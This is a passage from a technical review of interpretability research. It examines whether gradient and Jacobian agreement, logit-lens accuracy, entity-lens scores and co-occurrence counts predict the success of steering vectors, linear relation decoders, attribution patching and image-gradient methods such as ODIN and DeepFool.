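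Bas and Novak also measured success differently. A language model scored how strongly each steered answer expressed the trait, and they averaged the scores without subtracting the unsteered model's score, so a trait that the model shows anyway would count as a steering success. The study is useful mainly as a warning against judging a steering vector by its length.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports a much stronger correlation. Its score is logit-lens accuracy, or how often the logit lens's top word at a given layer is the right answer. Across 24 pairs of answer classes with matched prompts, a concept's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect, depending on the model. For "continent", accuracy was about 0.7 and steering worked well. For concepts involving odd and even numbers, accuracy and the steering effect were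 both close to zero. The score also helped to choose a layer. Steering a prompt about London towards "Paris" worked in two models at the layer chosen this way, but had no effect at the middle layer, which is the usual choice.

The correlation depends on the matched design. Across five more varied families of questions, such as arithmetic and analogies, it was 0.18 and not significant. Depth also affects the correlation, because both logit-lens accuracy and steering effects increase towards the output. When Billa compared layers within those five families, the overall correlation was 0.78, and a related measure that controls for depth was 0.51.

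Logit-lens accuracy is a form of decodability. It measures whether the last layer's decoding directions already work at an earlier layer, and does not compare gradients at different inputs. It may not depend much on the particular model. Accuracy measured in Gemma 2 2B predicted steering effects in Qwen 7B and Llama 8B with correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, almost as well as a score from the steered model itself. Local geometry specific to one model could not predict effects in others, so the accuracy probably reflects how well language models in general learn each concept.

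Billa also measured how much a small random change to the activations altered the logits. Layers where the logits changed more had weaker steering effects in all five families, with correlations from −0.73 to −0.99. The size of the logit change reflects the size of the Jacobian, not its consistency. It probably also reflects depth, since a change in an early layer passes through more of the network.

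In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to the Jacobian. They looked for "sharp" directions, in which a small change to the steering vector sharply changes the slope of the model's loss on a target word. The part of a typical steering vector that lay along these directions made up only 1 to 5 per cent of its squared length. Steering with that part alone favoured the opposite of the intended word on 53 to 100 per cent of inputs, across 36 combinations of model, behaviour and layer. Removing that part improved the generated text in all 25 combinations tested.

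They attribute the problem to Jacobians that vary erratically between inputs, but their measure does not establish this. Its main term averages JᵀHJ, where J is the Jacobian and H is a matrix that depends on the predicted probabilities. Like the gradient second-moment matrix, this average is large in a direction where the Jacobians are large, even if they agree perfectly. A direction that has the wrong effect on every input is not erratic either, and reversing it might make it useful. The experiment supports removing sharp components but does not show whether this works because the Jacobians disagree.

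### Predicting which relations a linear decoder can read

The relation decoders of Hernandez and colleagues, which average Jacobians over a few subjects, work much better for some relations than for others. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this in OLMo 3 7B, an open language model. A decoder for a country's capital matched the model's answer for 87.5 per cent of countries, while one for a person's father matched it for 7.5 per cent of people.

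They predicted these differences with an *entity lens*, which never uses the relation. For a country, it takes the Jacobians Jᵢ at eight other countries in the prompt "{} is known for" and computes

average of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where s is the activation vector of the country in question and the sᵢ are those of the other eight. The model's output layer turns the result into a ranked list of words. A relation gets a high score if the model's own answers typically rank near the top of this list.

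Across 28 relations, the score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the decoders' faithfulness. With so few relations, the uncertainty is large, and a standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 0.5 to 0.87. The correlation rose to 0.78 when Rohweder and colleagues controlled for how common the answer words are and how many subjects share each answer. Leaving out one type of subject at a time, such as people or countries, gave values between 0.70 and 0.80.

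The largest errors are related to how varied the model's answers are. The fitted line predicts that the decoder for a person's father will match the model about 45 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 7 per cent. Mothers and company CEOs are similar. These relations have hundreds of possible answers, nearly all different. For a person's university, the line's prediction is too low, at about 33 per cent compared with an actual 59 per cent. The model's first word is "University" for 54 of the 91 people, so a decoder can match it without using much information about the person.

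Some analysis choices weaken the study as a test of prediction. Rohweder and colleagues chose each decoder's layer and scaling factor from 36 combinations, using the same subjects on which they reported its faithfulness. This inflates faithfulness, probably most for the smallest relations, which have only about 20 subjects. They also corrected two relations about years, where the decoder and the model had both produced only a blank space, which counted as perfect agreement. The correction was justified, but the correlation would have been 0.42 without it, so two of the 28 relations can change the result a great deal.

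The remaining problem is that the correlation depends on the prompt's wording. In Qwen3 8B, the original wording gave a correlation of only 0.34. Rohweder and colleagues then tried other versions, which gave between 0.24 and 0.73, and reported 0.66 for a version with a line break in front. They had a technical reason for the line break, since the model's activations are unusually large at the first position. But they changed the score after seeing that it predicted poorly.

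They also compared the entity lens with the logit lens, which uses no Jacobian. The table gives each lens's rank correlation with faithfulness.

| Model | Entity lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The entity lens is clearly better in four models and has no advantage in the other three. It is still more dependable, because the logit lens fails badly in Pythia.

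### Why the entity lens does not measure Jacobian agreement

The entity lens measures how readily a subject brings an answer to the top of the model's predictions. It averages Jacobians without comparing them. Even if all the Jacobians for a relation were identical, the score would be low whenever "is known for" evoked something other than the answer. For example, most people are not known for their gender, even if the model represents it consistently.

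Rohweder and colleagues also favour this explanation and checked it with ordinary text generation. They asked the model to write about each subject and counted how often the correct answer appeared in the text. Across 14 relations, this frequency correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct answer in its top five.

The score is a weak predictor for individual facts. Within individual relations, the correlation between the answer's rank in the lens and its rank in the decoder ranged from −0.40 to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. Some names lead the model to the wrong entity. For the obscure actor Rolf Thommessen, the lens's top word is a fragment of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen offers a whistleblowing service.

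Another experiment by Rohweder and colleagues gives better evidence on whether Jacobians agree. A relation decoder consists of an averaged Jacobian and a constant, and they combined the constant from one relation with the Jacobian from another. They used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The ordinary decoder for capitals was correct for 12 countries, and it was still correct for 12 when they replaced its Jacobian with the one for largest cities. When they instead put the Jacobian for capitals into the decoder for largest cities, the number of correct answers fell from 12 to 8. Using the constant alone gave no correct answers.

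So the Jacobians for these two relations are similar enough to be partly interchangeable, and the constant largely determines whether the decoder outputs a capital or a largest city. When the replacement Jacobian came from a prompt about currencies, the decoder produced only 6 capitals and 5 largest cities. This suggests that Jacobians agree less when the prompts have less in common, although the samples are small. The missing test is to measure that agreement directly and compare it with faithfulness across all the relations.

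### Co-occurrence in the training data

Merullo and colleagues (2025) found that relation decoders are more faithful when subjects and objects often appear together in the training data. How often they appear together is a simpler predictor that doesn't require access to the model's activations. A model that has seen "France" and "Paris" together many times has had more opportunity to store the link in its representation of France.

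OLMo's training data are public, so Rohweder and colleagues could count how many documents mention both the subject and the object of each fact. The average count had a rank correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness. The correlation was 0.57 for documents that mention the object alone and 0.14 for those that mention the subject. Because the analysis tried many such measures on 28 relations, the differences between them may be due to chance.

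The entity lens did better than any of these counts in OLMo. The counts could still explain much of its success, since a subject should readily evoke an answer that often appears with it. The controls covered how likely the model is to produce each answer word in general, but not the document counts. A better test would check whether the lens still predicts which decoders work among relations with equal co-occurrence.

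Frequency could also confound any future test of Jacobian agreement. Frequent facts might have both consistent Jacobians and faithful decoders, and agreement would then predict faithfulness without adding information beyond word counts.

### Gradient steps in image networks

For image classifiers, the departure scale is a more direct test because researchers can measure it along the exact direction in which a method moves the image. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured it this way for two methods on four classifiers trained on ImageNet.

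ODIN detects images unlike those in the training data. Before computing its detection score, it changes every pixel in the direction that the gradient predicts will raise the score, usually by 0.357 gray levels. Along this direction, the median departure scale was between 0.015 and 0.13 gray levels, and the usual step was too long for the linear prediction in at least 93 per cent of images. The logarithm of the score typically rose by only 31 to 64 per cent of the predicted amount, but it did rise in at least 97.8 per cent of images.

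A method that relies on the size of the change would go wrong here, while one that needs only the sign would nearly always work, so the departure scale is a more useful warning for the first kind of method. The experiment did not test whether ODIN gets worse at detecting unusual images as its step goes further beyond the departure scale.

DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier assign it a different label. It treats the classifier as linear, steps just past the nearest predicted boundary between classes, and repeats if the label has not changed. The first step would always succeed on a linear classifier, but on the four classifiers tested it succeeded for 8.5 to 39.4 per cent of images.

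The departure scale predicted well whether the first step would change the label. A first step no longer than the departure scale changed the label in 57 to 90 per cent of images, depending on the classifier. A longer one changed it in 0.2 to 6 per cent of images for three classifiers and 25.5 per cent for ConvNeXt-T. The typical number of steps was one when the first step was within the departure scale, and three or four when it was more than ten times as long as that scale.

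A DeepFool step within the departure scale can still fail to cross the boundary. The step is set to go only 2 per cent past the boundary, but the departure scale counts a response as linear even if it is about 5 per cent shorter than predicted.

This is the clearest case of a measure of linearity predicting a tool's success, and the outcome, a changed label, is easy to check. However, the length of the first step may be a simpler predictor. The first step is long when the image is far from the boundary, and such images may need more steps for that reason alone. Comparing images with equally long first steps would show what the departure scale adds. The departure scale describes the neighbourhood of one image, so the result does not show that agreement between gradients at different images predicts anything.

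### Attribution patching

*Activation patching* measures how much one component of a network contributes to a difference between two prompts. One runs the network on both prompts, copies the component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how much the readout changes. This takes a separate run for every component. *Attribution patching* replaces these runs with a linear estimate,

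estimated effect = (a′ − a)·g(a),

where a and a′ are the component's activations in the two runs and g(a) is the readout's gradient in the first. One backward pass gives the gradient for every component at once.

The exact effect is (a′ − a) times the average gradient along the line from a to a′. The estimate uses the gradient at a instead, so it is wrong to the extent that the two gradients differ. If a ReLU is off in the first run, the estimated effect of any change to its input is zero, even if the patch would turn it on.

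Attention can cause larger errors in linear estimates. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token gets the weight 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 5 the weight is 0.993 and its slope is only 0.0066. If patching changes z to −5, the weight falls by 0.987, but the linear estimate is a fall of 0.066, about a fifteenth of the actual fall. At z = 0 the slope is 0.25, so the linear estimate for a change to z = 5 is a rise of 1.25, while the actual rise is 0.49.

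In the first case, the slope is exactly the same at z = −5 and z = 5, so someone who compared only the gradients for the two prompts might conclude that the linear estimate was reliable. A consistency score based only on the available inputs can miss changes in the slope between them.

The linear estimate is easier to trust for small components. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) changed single neurons by up to 2 units in either direction and recorded the probability of the correct word. The probability changed almost linearly for 92 to 97 per cent of neurons in six of the seven language models, and for 65 per cent in the seventh, Qwen2.5 7B. When they changed many neurons together, the predictions became less accurate, but the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons.

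One can check attribution patching by running exact patches for a sample of components. The sample should include some with low estimates, because checking only those with the highest estimates would reveal components that matter less than predicted but miss saturated ones like the attention head, which have low estimates.

### Concept vectors from gradient second moments

Beaglehole and colleagues build the steering vector from gradients. They train a nonlinear classifier to recognise a concept from a language model's activations, compute the second-moment matrix of the classifier's gradients, and use that matrix's top eigenvector as the steering vector.

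The top eigenvalue's share of the total would be a natural consistency score for this method, but it does not reflect the gradients' signs, so it cannot show whether moving along the vector strengthens the concept everywhere. The gradients also come from the added classifier, so they show only how to recognise the concept from the activations. Steering depends on how the language model's later layers respond, so predicting its success would also require the gradients of the model's own output.

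### The nearest test of gradient agreement

None of these studies tests whether agreement between a model's gradients, or between whole Jacobians, predicts how well a steering vector, relation decoder or averaged lens will work. There may be no published test of this yet.

The closest test is another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who used the gradients of single neurons to answer multiple-choice questions in 22 language tasks. On training questions, they recorded how consistently each neuron's gradient was highest, or lowest, for the correct answer. They then answered new questions by a vote among the most consistent neurons. In Llama 2 7B, accuracy fell gradually for groups of neurons further down the consistency ranking, and even the least consistent neurons did better than guessing.

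The score comes from training questions and the accuracy from held-out ones, so the design meets two of the four requirements. However, the consistency score is nearly the same measure as each neuron's accuracy on the training questions, so the experiment mostly shows that neurons that vote well on one set of questions also vote well on another. Zhao and colleagues also multiply each gradient by the sign of the neuron's activation, so a neuron with a constant gradient would seem inconsistent if its activation changed sign.

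The selected neurons worked almost equally well when the researchers changed the instructions or the worked examples in the prompt, but much less well when they changed the words that stood for the answers, which changes the readout. Gradient agreement measured for one readout may therefore reveal little about agreement for another, even if both express the same choice.

### What a threshold rule would get wrong

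Suppose a team wants a simple rule for when to trust a fixed steering vector. It computes R, the length of the mean unit gradient, for each of 100 readouts and trusts a readout's vector if R is at least 0.7. It then tests all 100 vectors and gets the hypothetical results below.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| R at least 0.7 | 30 | 10 |
| R below 0.7 | 15 | 45 |

The rule approved ten vectors that failed (false trust) and rejected fifteen that would have worked (false alarms). Raising the threshold would reduce false trust and increase false alarms. The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. False trust is worse if the vector is part of a safety measure, and false alarms are worse if the team only wants candidates for further testing.

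Here, 75 per cent of the approved vectors work, but that share would be lower for a harder set of behaviours. If only 10 in 100 vectors worked, and the rule's false-positive and false-negative rates stayed the same, it would approve about 7 that work and 16 that fail, so only 29 per cent of the approved vectors would work. A rank correlation, such as the 0.74 for the entity lens, gives neither percentage.

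Both kinds of error can occur even if the team measures R perfectly. One example of false trust is a readout that equals x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that, with all the data between 0 and 0.5. The gradient is 1 at every input, so R is 1, but adding 4 to the activation lowers the readout at every input. The earlier example of 100 perpendicular gradients would cause a false alarm, because R is only 0.1 even though small steps along one fixed vector work at every input.

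Two readouts with the same R can also differ in how often steering has the wrong effect. If 85 per cent of the gradients point in one direction and 15 per cent in the opposite direction, R is 0.7, and a small step along the mean has the wrong effect on 15 per cent of inputs. If every gradient is about 46 degrees from the mean, R is also 0.7, but a small step along the mean never has the wrong effect.

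A more direct score would be the share of inputs where g(x)·v is negative, for the vector v that the team plans to add. One could compute this score on one set of prompts and compare it with the share of other prompts that steering pushes the wrong way, at several strengths and for behaviours not used to choose the threshold. Braun's 36 behaviours would be a convenient starting point because agreement among activation differences and the length of the steering vector are already available as baseline predictors.
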